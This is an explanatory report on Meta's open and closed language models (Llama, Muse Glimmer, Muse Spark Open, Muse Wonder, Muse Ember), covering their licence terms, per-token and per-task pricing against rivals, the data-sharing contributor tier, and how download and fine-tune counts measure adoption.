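# Meta's Open-Weight Language Models: Prices, Adoption and the Loss-Leader Question

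## Meta's open and closed models since 2023

Meta Platforms, the American company that owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, released the first of its Llama large language models in February 2023. A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting what comes next; newer ones also read images and other media. For three years Meta was known mainly for giving its models away. Anyone who accepted the licence could download a Llama model and run it. Since April 2026 Meta's new models have carried the name Muse. Meta publishes some Muse models for anyone to download and sells access to others, at prices well below those of its rivals OpenAI and Anthropic.

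Meta earns almost all of its revenue from advertising, so that revenue may be subsidizing the models' low prices. Each model needs a separate assessment of whether advertising subsidizes it and whether developers and businesses use it for real work, because Meta's costs and income differ greatly from one model to the next.

### What a model is and what it takes to run one

A model consists mostly of numbers called parameters or weights. Training is a long computation that adjusts these numbers until the model predicts text well, and its cost doesn't depend on how many people later use the model. Inference means running the finished model to produce answers, and its cost rises with every answer. Models read and write text in tokens, which are often only part of a word, and sellers bill by the token.

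A model has open weights if its developer lets others download and run the trained parameters, under whatever licence the developer sets. Journalists and executives often call such models "open source", though the stricter use of that phrase rules out many of the restrictions in these licences. With a closed (or proprietary) model, the developer keeps control of the weights and customers see only the outputs.

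A model's size affects the cost of running it through both memory and computation. A dense model uses every parameter to process every token. A mixture-of-experts model divides much of its network into sub-networks called "experts", and a small routing component selects a few of them for each token. Its total number of parameters determines how much memory it needs, while the number of active parameters, those used for a given token, largely determines how much computation each token takes.

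Meta has two open Muse models. Muse Glimmer is a dense model with 30 billion parameters. Muse Spark Open is a mixture of experts with 816 billion parameters, of which 42 billion are active for each token. Spark Open is therefore 27 times as large as Glimmer but does only about 1.4 times as much arithmetic per token.

Muse Spark Open must hold all its parameters in memory, including those not active for a given token. At one byte per parameter, a common compressed format, it fills 816 gigabytes, far more than a laptop holds. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes running it on two Apple desktop computers with up to 512 gigabytes of memory each, which can read that memory at 1.2 terabytes per second. At that speed, the 42 billion active parameters take about 35 milliseconds to read, which would allow somewhat under 30 tokens a second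 if the two machines work in turn. A dense model of the same total size would need about 0.7 seconds for each token.

### Downloading, renting and buying

Someone who downloads an open-weight model pays for the machines and electricity to run it. Meta bears none of this inference cost and receives no money unless the licence requires a fee. Meta also learns very little about how the model is used, and users are hard to count, because a model running on a company's own servers sends no usage data back to the developer.

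Most businesses would rather not run an 816-billion-parameter model themselves. They can rent it from a host, a company other than the developer that runs an open-weight model and sells access to it through an API, a paid connection that lets the customer's software send requests and receive answers. On the day it released Muse Spark Open, Meta named Baseten, Fireworks AI, Groq, Modal, Nebius, OpenRouter and Together AI as hosts, though OpenRouter is a marketplace that passes requests on to other companies' machines. The host pays for the computing and sets its own price. Since several hosts sell the same model and have no social network revenue to cover losses, their prices give an outsider some idea of what serving the model costs. Nebius's prices are weaker evidence than the others'. *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) describes Nebius as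 a Dutch company that receives substantial investment from Meta.

Customers can use a closed model only by buying access from its maker. Meta runs the model, pays for the computing, keeps the revenue and sets the price. This is the only one of the three routes on which Meta could lose money on each token it sells, so the loss-leader dispute is mostly about Meta's own API and much less about the models it gives away.

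According to TrustList's *Muse Ember* (2026), a software directory entry, customers can now also use Meta's closed models through Google Cloud and Oracle Cloud. These companies differ from the hosts described above because they offer the closed models by agreement with Meta, whereas any firm that meets the licence terms can download Muse Spark Open and try to undercut other hosts' prices.

### Llama, 2023 to 2025

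The first Llama, released in February 2023, came in sizes from 7 to 65 billion parameters. Meta gave the weights only to researchers who applied for them, but copies were circulating online within days. Llama 2 followed in July 2023, under a licence that let most businesses use it, and Llama 3 in April 2024. Meta added a dense model of 405 billion parameters to the Llama 3 generation that July. The *Fortune* article *Meta launches new open-weight AI models, as Mark Zuckerberg knocks U.S. ‘restrictions’* (Nolan, 2026) credits the Llama family with giving Meta influence over the wider AI industry, even as rivals took in more revenue by selling access to closed models. During these years, the best model Meta had released was also the one it gave away.

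Llama 4, released in April 2025, was the first Llama generation to use a mixture of experts. Its two models, Scout and Maverick, had 109 billion and 400 billion parameters, with 17 billion active in each. *Life After Llama*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, recounts critics' allegations that answers to benchmark tests had got into the training data, which would have inflated the scores. A Meta AI executive, who has since left, denied at the time that the company had trained on test sets, saying "that's simply not true and we would never do that" (Fortune, 2026). Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) describes the response to the Llama family, from users and in independent rankings, as "middling".

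Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, responded by rebuilding the company's AI organisation. In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49 percent of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and made Scale's co-founder, Alexandr Wang, its chief AI officer. Wang's new group, Meta Superintelligence Labs, recruited researchers with pay packages that *Life After Llama* puts in the hundreds of millions of dollars. The group released its first model about nine months later.

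### Muse Spark and the turn to closed models

That model, Muse Spark, was released on 8 April 2026 as a closed model. Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026) called this a pivot from the company's earlier strategy. Meta did not publish the model's parameter count or architecture. Consumers could use Muse Spark for free in the Meta AI chatbot, but Meta offered an API preview only to selected partners. Developers who had built on Llama therefore had no successor to download, and most could not buy API access either.

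By Meta's own account, its turn away from open models was only partial. Ars Technica reported that Zuckerberg wrote on the day of the release that the Muse family would include new open models. Quartz (2026) also reported that Meta hoped to open future versions. Meta still lists Llama 3 and Llama 4 on its developer site beside the Muse models.

Three months later, Meta released the Meta Model API, its first paid access to its models, along with Muse Spark 1.1, an upgraded but still closed model. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark 1.1*, dated 9 July 2026, presents it as a model for agentic tasks, in which a model works through many steps and operates other software. As *Meta Sparks A Price War*, also from DeepLearning.AI, notes, Meta went from being the open alternative to OpenAI with Llama to being the low-cost competitor with its closed Muse models.

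In early August Meta added its own coding agent, Muse Code, on top of the API and released it together with Muse Spark 1.2. A coding agent is a tool that lets a model read, write and test software in a developer's project. Meta trained the two together so that the model would work best in Muse Code, according to the announcement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (Willison (2026), in *Introducing Muse Code and Muse Spark 1.2*).

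### The partial return to open weights

Within a week, on 10 August, Meta released Muse Glimmer, its first open-weight language model since Llama. Meta made Glimmer by distillation, in which a small model learns from the output of a larger one, in this case the closed Muse Spark. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) recommends it for work on a user's own machine, where documents need not be sent off-site. Running it locally is feasible because its 30 billion parameters, at half a byte each, take up about 15 gigabytes.

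Zuckerberg published a 6,500-word essay the same day, arguing that a handful of companies should not control powerful AI. More importantly, Meta promised to also release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, which Nolan described as the company's most advanced model on the market. If Meta had released them that day, it would have restored the Llama arrangement, in which its best model was also free.

By the time the weights came out, Meta already had a newer model. It released Muse Spark 1.3 in Muse Code and the API on 2 September, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* (2026). On 12 October it introduced two closed models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) describes them as the company's most capable models and says they build on larger base models than Muse Spark 1.3 does. Muse Wonder is sold through the API and Muse Code,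 while Muse Wonder Full is available only to Muse Code subscribers.

Muse Spark Open followed three days later, on 15 October. According to Kitson, who cites Bloomberg, Wang said that Meta generally does not open its most advanced technology, for reasons of security and performance, but wants to keep offering good open alternatives. This is the clearest statement of the policy so far, and it differs from Meta's practice in the Llama years and from what a reader of the August essay might have expected.

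Meta calls Muse Spark Open "the open-weight version of Muse Spark" and gives no version number in the text. It is probably based on version 1.2, given the August promise. It is not an exact copy of the model Meta had been selling, because Meta gave it additional safety training before releasing the weights.

Meta's next release, Muse Ember, was closed again. It came out on 9 November and is designed for the short, repetitive jobs that software agents do in large numbers, such as extracting data or sorting requests. Meta's *Introducing Our Smallest, Most Efficient Model* (2026) offers it through the API. If "smallest" includes the open models, Ember has fewer than 30 billion parameters. TrustList lists it as proprietary and as the first model Meta trained with the help of Muse Wonder Full. On 8 December Meta released an update that it describes as more capable and cheaper per task (Meta's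 *Muse Ember 1.1* (2026)).

| Date | Model | Weights | Size or availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | Llama | For approved researchers | 7 to 65 billion parameters |
| July 2023 | Llama 2 | Open | Up to 70 billion |
| April 2024 | Llama 3 | Open | Up to 405 billion (from July 2024) |
| April 2025 | Llama 4 | Open | 109 and 400 billion, 17 billion active in each |
| 8 April 2026 | Muse Spark | Closed | Meta's own apps; API preview for selected partners |
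| 9 July 2026 | Muse Spark 1.1 | Closed | First model on the paid API |
| Early August 2026 | Muse Spark 1.2 | Closed at release | API and Muse Code |
| 10 August 2026 | Muse Glimmer | Open | 30 billion, dense |
| 2 September 2026 | Muse Spark 1.3 | Closed | API and Muse Code |
| 12 October 2026 | Muse Wonder | Closed | API and Muse Code |
| 12 October 2026 | Muse Wonder Full | Closed | Muse Code subscribers only |
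| 15 October 2026 | Muse Spark Open | Open | 816 billion, 42 billion active |
| 9 November 2026 | Muse Ember | Closed | API and Muse Code; version 1.1 on 8 December |

### The free model, the cheap model and the best model

Reports that Meta's AI is free, that it costs a fraction of what OpenAI charges and that it competes with the best in the world refer to different models. The free models are Muse Glimmer and Muse Spark Open. The cheap ones, which Meta runs and sells through its API, are mainly Muse Spark 1.3 and Muse Ember. Meta's best model is Muse Wonder Full, which developers can neither download nor call through the API.

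Muse Spark Open is the only large Muse model whose size is public, so anyone estimating what Meta spends on inference will start from its 42 billion active parameters. That figure may well apply to Muse Spark 1.3 too, assuming Meta kept the same design between versions. It almost certainly does not apply to Muse Wonder, which has a larger base model, or to Ember, which is much smaller. Adoption of the open model also differs from adoption of Meta's API. A company that rents Muse Spark Open from Together AI is using a Meta model without being a customer of Meta's API, and what it pays Together AI is not evidence of whether Meta's own prices are sustainable.

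### The agent called Muse

Meta also uses the name Muse on its own for a consumer product, a personal agent that books travel, fills in forms or sends emails for people who write to it in an app or in WhatsApp. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), the agent runs on the Muse Spark model. Meta announced in October that Muse Wonder would soon power parts of it, for paying subscribers first.

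Meta launched the agent in the United States on 8 September 2026, the date given in Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) and in an Associated Press report, ABC News' *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026). The agent is easy to confuse with Muse Glimmer, which Meta released on 10 August, the same day Zuckerberg promoted the coming agent in his essay.

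The agent has a free tier and subscriptions at $20 and $100 a month. Its users are consumers who chose an app, usually without thinking about the underlying model. The same is true of people who use the Meta AI chatbot in Instagram or WhatsApp. These products could reach hundreds of millions of people even if no outside business chose to build on a Muse model, so their user numbers don't measure adoption by developers.

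## Licence terms and prices

Anyone can use Muse Glimmer for free. Muse Spark Open is free for most developers, but a large company that builds it into a product needs a separate agreement with Meta. Muse Spark 1.3, a closed model, costs developers less than a tenth of the usual price if they let Meta train on their data.

### Open weights and open source

The usual definition of open-source software, maintained by the non-profit Open Source Initiative, requires a licence to let anyone use, change and pass on the software for any purpose. A model with open weights can fail to meet this definition, because its developer can publish the weights while forbidding certain uses or charging certain companies.

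Meta released Muse Glimmer under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that allows commercial use and resale as long as copies keep the licence text and copyright notices. In *Meta's Bold Open-Weight Bet Is Meant to Muse Developers*, Saini (2026) quotes Amanda Brock, who runs the British industry body OpenUK, calling it "a true open source licence without any commercial restrictions". Brock added that the model isn't fully open source, because Meta published only the weights, not the training data, code or other components. Users can run Glimmer and train it further, but they can't rebuild it from scratch or check whether its training data included answers to benchmark tests, as critics alleged Llama 4's did.

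In August, Constellation Research predicted in *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model with open Muse Spark 1.2* that Muse Spark 1.2 would "also go open source". Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open in October under its own licence, which has conditions that the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source doesn't allow.

### The Llama licences

Meta's earlier licences were also custom. ConductAtlas' *Llama Community License Agreement* summarises the one for Llama 3. A business could build on the model and share it for free if it showed the words "Built with Meta Llama 3" on any public-facing product and followed Meta's acceptable-use policy. It couldn't use Llama's output to improve a competing language model. A company with more than 700 million monthly active users, counting its affiliates, had to ask Meta for a separate licence. Only a handful of companies are that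 large, and most of them compete directly with Meta, so the limit didn't affect ordinary businesses.

By Llama 4, Meta had replaced the ban on training other models with a naming rule. The *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* required anyone who used Llama or its output to improve a model, and then distributed that model, to put "Llama" at the start of its name. Meta also withheld the rights to Llama 4's multimodal models from companies based in the European Union, according to the copy of the policy in ScanCode LicenseDB. Both Llama 4 models are multimodal, accepting images as well as text, so these companies had no licence to build on either of them, though they could use products that other companies had built.

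Meta has since dropped two of these restrictions from the terms of its paid API. ConductAtlas' *Meta — Llama API Terms of Service* (2026) records that on 9 July, when the Llama API became the Meta Model API, Meta removed the 700-million-user limit and the European ban on multimodal access. The change applies to customers who buy access from Meta and doesn't alter the licences on the Llama weights.

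### The Muse Model License

Meta says in its announcement of Muse Spark Open that the new Muse Model License has "limited commercial terms, which allow many developers to use the model for free". In *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (2026), Nathan Lambert, a researcher who writes a newsletter about open models, finds that the licence includes nearly all the restrictive terms that developers of open models have tried in recent years.

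A company that uses the model in a product must display "Built with Muse". Llama's licence had a similar requirement, and Lambert observes that almost nobody complied with it. Users must also accept an acceptable-use policy, which lists things they may not do with the model. Such a policy alone disqualifies the licence as open source, however reasonable its prohibitions are.

The same conditions apply to the model's outputs and to derivatives, which are models made by modifying or further training Muse Spark Open. This creates a problem for companies that train a smaller model on synthetic data from a larger one, because the smaller model may come under Meta's conditions even if it contains none of Meta's weights. Lambert considers it legally unclear whether a company can safely use Muse Spark Open in this way.

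The revenue threshold is the licence term that matters most to businesses. Summaries disagree on whether it is $20 million in total or $20 million a month, and on whether it applies only to hosts or to any company with a product that uses the model. In Lambert's reading, a company that deploys the model and makes more than $20 million a month across its entire business needs a separate licence from Meta.

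The monthly figure is much more likely to be right. Without a time period, the limit would eventually apply to almost every company that stayed in business. A monthly limit also has a precedent in the licence for Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *A new kind of badgeware license?*, a message from Stef to an Open Source Initiative mailing list, quotes a clause that applies to products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue. Moonshot counted the product's revenue, though, and asked only that large users display the name "Kimi K2".

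It is less certain that the threshold covers products as well as hosting. Lambert's account is the most detailed and doesn't limit the clause to hosts. Some summaries mention only hosts, which may be because other developers set similar limits so that, as Lambert explains, they can negotiate a share of the revenue when hosts resell access. The wording matters most to a company with a Muse product and yearly revenue between $20 million and $240 million, which should check the licence file that Meta publishes with the weights.

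If Lambert is right, Meta has become much stricter with established businesses than it was under the Llama licences. Many thousands of companies make more than $240 million a year. A supermarket chain of that size would need Meta's agreement to use Muse Spark Open in a customer-service chatbot, even if the chatbot earned nothing. The licence permits internal research and applications, so the chain could apparently run the model for its own staff without Meta's agreement.

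| | Llama 3 | Muse Glimmer | Muse Spark Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence | Llama Community License | Apache 2.0 | Muse Model License |
| Who needs a separate deal | Companies with over 700 million monthly users | Nobody | Companies making over $20 million a month, in Lambert's reading |
| Label on products | "Built with Meta Llama 3" | None | "Built with Muse" |
| Acceptable-use policy | Yes | No | Yes |
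| Using outputs to train other models | Not for competing language models | Allowed | Legally unclear |

No court has ruled on the Muse licence. Lambert expects many companies to ignore parts of it and Meta to pursue only egregious violations, and notes that licences haven't so far determined which models people adopt. This forecast is probably right for start-ups. A large company whose lawyers review every piece of software it installs is less likely to risk a violation, and the threshold applies to companies of that kind.

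### What Meta charges per token

Meta began charging developers on 9 July 2026, and *Meta launches Muse Spark 1.1* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported the new paid tier the same day. The price was $1.25 per million input tokens and $4.25 per million output tokens. Meta kept that price for Muse Spark 1.2 in August and 1.3 in September, and it is now the standard-tier price.

Input tokens are everything the customer sends, including instructions, documents and the conversation so far. Output tokens are everything the model writes, including the reasoning it generates before its answer. Output tokens cost more because the model produces them one after another, whereas it can process many input tokens at once. Customers pay the full output price for the reasoning even though they don't see it, as eesel AI's *Meta Muse Spark 1.1 pricing* (2026) points out.

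In early August, Meta released Muse Spark 1.2 and introduced the contributor tier, priced at $0.10 for input and $0.20 for output. In exchange for the lower price, customers let Meta train future models on their prompts and the model's answers. Meta's *Models*, a page of the API documentation, identifies both tiers of Muse Spark 1.2 as the same checkpoint, or saved version of the weights. The discount has no end date, according to *Day 0 support*, a notice from LiteLLM, whose software connects developers to many models.

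Both tiers have a third price, for cached input. An agent working on a long task sends its whole history with every request, and most of that history is the same as the last time. Meta's servers can reuse the results of processing the repeated part. Meta's product page, *Muse Spark 1.3*, lists cached input at $0.15 per million tokens in the standard tier and $0.002 in the contributor tier. The cached part has to come at the start of the request, unchanged, so developers save money by putting fixed instructions first and new material last.

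Meta's two newer closed models are the most and least expensive on its price list. Muse Wonder costs $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, according to *Muse Wonder API Pricing & Speed* (2026), a listing on the price-tracking site ModelIndex.ai. Muse Ember costs $0.10 and $0.50. Meta triples all of Ember's rates for requests of more than 200,000 input tokens, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Prices Muse Ember at $0.10 Per Million Input Tokens* (2026). Even the tripled rates are well below those of Muse Spark, which has no such surcharge.

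| Model and tier | Available from | Input | Cached input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark, standard | 9 July 2026 | $1.25 | $0.15 | $4.25 |
| Muse Spark, contributor | Early August 2026 | $0.10 | $0.002 | $0.20 |
| Muse Wonder | 12 October 2026 | $4.00 | $0.20 | $20.00 |
| Muse Ember, up to 200,000 input tokens | 9 November 2026 | $0.10 | $0.004 | $0.50 |
| Muse Ember, longer requests | 9 November 2026 | $0.30 | $0.012 | $1.50 |

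*Prices in US dollars per million tokens.*

New accounts receive a one-time $20 credit, which buys 16 million input tokens or 4.7 million output tokens of Muse Spark at standard rates. Meta charges $2.50 per thousand web searches by Muse Spark, on top of the cost of the tokens. At launch, only developers in the United States could sign up, and they had to join a waiting list, according to *Meta Sparks A Price War*.

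### What hosts charge for the open models

Renting Muse Spark Open from a host saves a company nothing compared with buying Muse Spark 1.3 from Meta. On 16 October, the day after the release, ModelIndex.ai's *Muse Spark Open API Pricing & Speed* (2026) listed Baseten, Fireworks, Modal, Nebius and Together, all at Meta's prices of $1.25 for input and $4.25 for output. Four also charged Meta's $0.15 for cached input, and Nebius listed no cached price.

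Five companies with different hardware and contracts are unlikely to have set the same price based on their own costs. They most likely copied Meta's price, so these launch-day prices are poor evidence of what the model costs to serve. Even at the same price, a customer may prefer one of these hosts to Meta, for example to keep data away from Meta or to run a version trained on its own material.

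Hosts' prices for Muse Glimmer have spread out. *Muse Glimmer 30B API Pricing & Speed* (2026) lists ModelRun as the cheapest host on 2 December, at $0.25 for input and $1.10 for output. DeepInfra charged $0.30 and $1.20. Together charged $0.35 and $1.50, and about a quarter more under a separate US listing. All of these prices are more than twice what Meta charges for Muse Ember, the small model it sells, so developers who don't run their own machines pay more for Muse Glimmer even though Meta gives it away.

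### The blended price

Comparing two models by their input and output prices separately can give two different answers. A blended price combines them into one figure for a given mix of tokens. If a customer sends *r* input tokens for every output token, then:

Blended price = (*r* × input price + output price) ÷ (*r* + 1)

Agents take in far more tokens than they produce. *The ads model reimagines AI APIs*, a post on the investor Tunguz's blog, assumes 30 input tokens for each output token. At that ratio, Muse Spark's standard tier averages (30 × $1.25 + $4.25) ÷ 31, or about $1.35 per million tokens, and the contributor tier averages (30 × $0.10 + $0.20) ÷ 31, or about $0.10. The contributor discount is therefore 92 percent. What it implies about the value of the data depends partly on what the tokens cost Meta.

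The blended price depends on the ratio of input to output tokens. A writing assistant that reads three tokens for each one it produces would cost $2.00 per million tokens in the standard tier, 50 percent more than the agent. Caching lowers the price. If 80 percent of the agent's input is cached, its average input price in the standard tier falls from $1.25 to $0.37, and its blended price falls to about $0.50. Quoted comparisons often leave out caching, which makes agents look more expensive to run than they are.

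### Meta's prices against its rivals'

Zuckerberg has claimed that Meta charges about a quarter of what its rivals do. This is accurate for Muse Spark when compared with OpenAI's and Anthropic's leading models of mid-2026. The competitors' prices below come from a developer guide by the software firm Lushbinary. The last two columns show blended prices, calculated with the blended-price formula at 30 to 1.

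| Model | Input | Output | Blended | Muse Spark's standard price as a share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.3, standard | $1.25 | $4.25 | $1.35 | |
| OpenAI GPT-5.5 | $5.00 | $30.00 | $5.81 | 23% |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 4.7 | $5.00 | $25.00 | $5.65 | 24% |
| Google Gemini 3.1 Pro | $1.25 | $10.00 | $1.53 | 88% |
| Muse Wonder | $4.00 | $20.00 | $4.52 | 30% |

Google is a clear exception. Even if Muse Spark's real price were 50 percent higher than the one Lushbinary gives, it would still be 59 percent of the price of Google's model. All three companies have since released newer models, so the table shows the market in July, when Meta entered it, rather than in December.

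The claim also depends on which Meta model is compared. Lambert ranks Muse Wonder behind only Anthropic's Opus 5.5 on traditional benchmarks, and about level with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Wonder is therefore the model to compare with rivals' best, and it costs about 80 percent of what OpenAI and Anthropic charged for theirs in mid-2026. For Wonder to be a quarter of the price, those companies would now have to charge around $16 for input and $80 for output.

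Muse Spark may not be comparable to the flagship models. On Meta's own product page, version 1.3 roughly matches GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 on several coding and agent benchmarks, but an independent comparison of the earlier version 1.1 was less favourable. *Meta Sparks A Price War* reports that Muse Spark 1.1 tied with GPT-5.6 Luna and the Chinese model GLM-5.2 on the Intelligence Index, a score that the testing company Artificial Analysis compiles from several benchmarks. Luna appears to be OpenAI's small, inexpensive line, since Meta compared Ember with GPT-6 Luna, the successor to GPT-5.6 Luna. Meta's price advantage over models of equal ability is probably less than fourfold.

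Chinese developers were already charging less than Meta's standard tier before Meta introduced it. At the end of 2025, DeepSeek charged $0.28 for input and $0.42 for output for its V3.2 model, a blended price about a fifth of that of Muse Spark's standard tier. Only Muse Spark's contributor tier is cheaper than V3.2. V3.2 is old and much weaker than Muse Spark, so the price gap between equally good models may well be different now. Still, Zuckerberg's claim makes sense only as a comparison with American companies.

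Meta's pricing surprised people who follow the market. Before the API opened, Lushbinary expected Muse Spark to cost $3 to $6 for input and $20 to $30 for output, reasoning that it performed about as well as GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7. Meta charged less than half the low estimate for input. Three months later, it priced Muse Wonder within that input range.

### Price per finished task

The cost of a task depends on token prices and on how many tokens the model needs, which varies between models. To calculate it, multiply the numbers of new input, cached input and output tokens by their respective prices and add the results. If the customer retries after each failure, the average cost of a success is the cost of an attempt divided by the success rate. A model that costs $0.30 per attempt and succeeds half the time therefore costs as much per success as one that costs $0.60 per attempt and always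 succeeds.

Meta charged the same for Muse Spark 1.1 and 1.2, but the average cost of a task in Artificial Analysis's tests rose from $0.29 to $0.40, according to Kharisma (2026), *Meta Muse Spark 1.2 pricing*. Upgrading could therefore have raised customers' bills by 37 percent. Meta has told developers that version 1.3 uses about 25 percent fewer tokens than 1.2 in internal tests. If that carries over to Artificial Analysis's tests, a task would cost about $0.30.

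The gap between Muse Ember and Muse Spark also narrows on this measure. At 30 to 1, Ember's blended price is $0.11, a twelfth of Spark's. According to TrustList, Artificial Analysis puts Ember at $0.14 per task, about half the estimate for Spark 1.3. Ember probably needs several times as many tokens to do the same work, though Artificial Analysis may have changed its tests between August and November. Ember is still a good deal for the customer, because it scores 36 on the index and Spark 1.3 scores 37.

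A model with higher token prices can even cost less per task. Suppose an agent is fixing a bug in a large program. At each step it takes in 4,000 tokens of new material, writes 1,000 tokens and resends everything from the earlier steps, including its own output, as cached input. Muse Spark 1.3 makes some mistakes and needs 50 steps, while the more expensive Muse Wonder needs 20. The step counts are invented, but the prices are Meta's.

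| | Muse Spark 1.3, 50 steps | Muse Wonder, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| New input | 200,000 tokens, $0.25 | 80,000 tokens, $0.32 |
| Cached input | 6.1 million tokens, $0.92 | 950,000 tokens, $0.19 |
| Output | 50,000 tokens, $0.21 | 20,000 tokens, $0.40 |
| Total | $1.38 | $0.91 |

Wonder's blended price is more than three times Spark's, but in this example Wonder costs a third less. This is mainly because it takes fewer steps, and the total amount of resent history grows with roughly the square of the number of steps. Wonder would remain cheaper up to 27 steps. If it needed all 50, it would cost about $3, more than twice as much as Spark. A company choosing between the two has to run both on a sample of its own tasks, since the published prices don't show how many steps each will take.

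Meta now also advertises some of its models on cost per task. It claims that Ember matches the best score of Anthropic's small model, Claude Haiku 5.5, at about a third of the cost (Meta's announcement). The scores come from Artificial Analysis, but Meta estimated Ember's costs itself.

### What contributor customers give up

The contributor tier grew out of an earlier arrangement for free use. Under the API terms of 8 July, Meta could train on the data of customers who paid nothing but promised not to train on the data of those who paid. In the revision of 5 August, which ConductAtlas has compared with the earlier terms, Meta replaced "unpaid" and "paid" services with "discounted" and "standard" ones. Paying customers must now choose the standard tier to be guaranteed that Meta won't train on their data.

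On the discounted tier, Meta may use prompts and answers to train, evaluate and improve its AI models, products and services. It promises to separate the text from the customer's account before training, but its staff and systems may review text that is still linked to the account for quality or safety. Customers must also accept that a future model could give other people answers similar or identical to what they submitted. Removing a company's name from code doesn't prevent this, because the model may still reproduce the code.

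Meta forbids customers on its contributor tier to submit personal, sensitive or confidential information, including any software code that they want or have promised to keep secret. They can't exclude individual requests from training. They must also find out where their users are, because Meta excludes some countries from the tier and doesn't check locations itself. A developer whose app lets the public type freely will find these rules hard to follow, since people enter names, health problems and passwords without being asked.

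The tier suits work in which the text is already public or has no value to anyone else. A volunteer project with public code, a researcher sorting published articles or a developer testing a prototype on made-up data loses little by sending that text to Meta. A hospital or law firm can't use the tier for patient or client files, and most software companies can't use it for their main product unless they publish the code.

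According to LiteLLM, Meta also limits contributor customers to 100 requests a minute per team, compared with 3,000 in the standard tier. If each agent sends a request every six seconds, a team can run ten agents at once. That is enough for a small group of programmers but not for a busy commercial service.

Because both tiers run the same model, a company can send public material to the contributor tier and everything else to the standard tier. Switching only requires changing the model name in the request, but someone has to decide what is confidential and make sure the software follows that decision. For light users, the saving may not justify the effort. A team that uses a billion tokens a month, with 30 input tokens for every output token and no caching, would pay about $1,350 in the standard tier and $103 in the contributor tier.

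On the standard tier, Meta doesn't train on customers' content, but it keeps that content for as long as it needs to provide the service, comply with the law and look for abuse. A company that can't let any outside firm store its data would have to run an open model on its own machines.

OpenAI has done something similar to Meta's contributor tier, although Tunguz describes the tier as a kind of barter that no other model developer offers. In paulkrush's thread *Muse Code and Muse Spark 1.2* on the forum Hacker News, one commenter pointed out that OpenAI already gave free API usage to customers who shared their data, and another replied that it did so only for "some" users. Meta, by contrast, publishes a price that any eligible customer can choose.

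## How adoption is measured, with Llama as the example

A company has adopted a model if it uses the model repeatedly for work it would pay for, or would miss if the model disappeared. Downloading a model or trying it for an afternoon isn't adoption. Neither is exposure, which means using a product without choosing the model inside it. According to Mezha's *Meta reports that its Llama AI models have been downloaded 1.2 billion* (2025), Meta said in April 2025 that its assistant had about a billion users. The assistant then ran on Llama, but few of those users had chosen the model.

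Nobody can directly count private use of an open model, so estimates of its adoption rely on indirect measures. Llama is a useful test of these measures. It was the leading family of open models in 2024 but lost that position within about a year, and the measures differ on how far it fell.

### Downloads

Llama had reached 650 million downloads by December 2024. It passed a billion in March 2025, when Meta's *Celebrating 1 Billion Downloads of Llama* (2025) presented the number as progress towards giving everyone access to AI. On 29 April Meta announced that the total had reached 1.2 billion.

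Independent counts are much lower. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 language models on Hugging Face, the site where most developers publish and download open models. It counted 323.7 million Llama downloads by the start of September 2025, just over a quarter of what Meta had claimed four months earlier.

Both figures count downloads rather than users, and differences in counting could explain the gap. Lambert and Brand's count starts in November 2023, nine months after the first Llama, and covers a single site. They also removed days with abnormal spikes from the period up to July 2025. Meta's total may include downloads from other sites and downloads of models that other people made from Llama.

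Hugging Face counts a download whenever software requests a model's files. This can overstate adoption, because many companies test their programs automatically after each change, and every test may fetch the same model again. Bots add to the total. The count can also be far too low, because a business can download a model once and copy it to a thousand servers.

Small models get most of the automated requests because they load quickly and run on cheap machines. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters account for about three quarters of the downloads that Lambert and Brand track. The most popular Llama model, an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, had been downloaded 152.4 million times by May 2026.

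Meta published Llama 3.1 405B, the largest Llama model, in a raw form and in a form trained to follow instructions. Most products need the instruction-trained form, but it had only 3.9 million downloads, compared with 20.6 million for the raw form. Researchers do use raw models, but automated requests probably account for much of the difference.

To make fairer comparisons, Lambert and Brand divide a model's downloads by those of a strong competitor of similar size and age:

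Relative adoption = downloads of the model after *t* days ÷ downloads of the tenth-ranked model in its size class after *t* days

A score above 1 means the model is ahead of the tenth-ranked one. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 120B scored about 20 after 180 days. The score corrects for size and age but not for automated requests, which may be more common for some models than for others of the same size.

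Lambert and Brand don't give scores for Llama 4, but they list the ten most downloaded models in each size class. Neither Scout nor Maverick was on these lists in May 2026, 13 months after release. Scout would have needed only about 3.5 million downloads to make the list for its class. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released nine months before Maverick, was still second in Maverick's class.

Alibaba's Qwen, a Chinese family of open models, overtook Llama in total downloads in August 2025 and had 942.1 million by March 2026. Llama had 476.0 million by then, up 47 percent in about six months without a new model. Some of that growth may come from a change in method, since Lambert and Brand stopped removing spikes from August 2025 onwards. The rest could come from companies setting up more servers with a model they like, or from old test scripts that nobody has updated, but download figures can't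 distinguish between these.

### Models built on Llama

Developers often fine-tune an open model, which means training it further on their own examples. If they publish the result on Hugging Face, they can tag it with the name of the original. Counting these tags shows which models people build on, and building on a model takes more effort than downloading it.

Lambert and Brand count a derived model only if it has more than five downloads, and they leave out copies merely repackaged to run on a laptop. By their count, Llama's share of new derived models peaked at 44 percent in August 2024 and had fallen to 11 percent by February 2026. Qwen's share rose from 1 percent in January 2024 to 69 percent.

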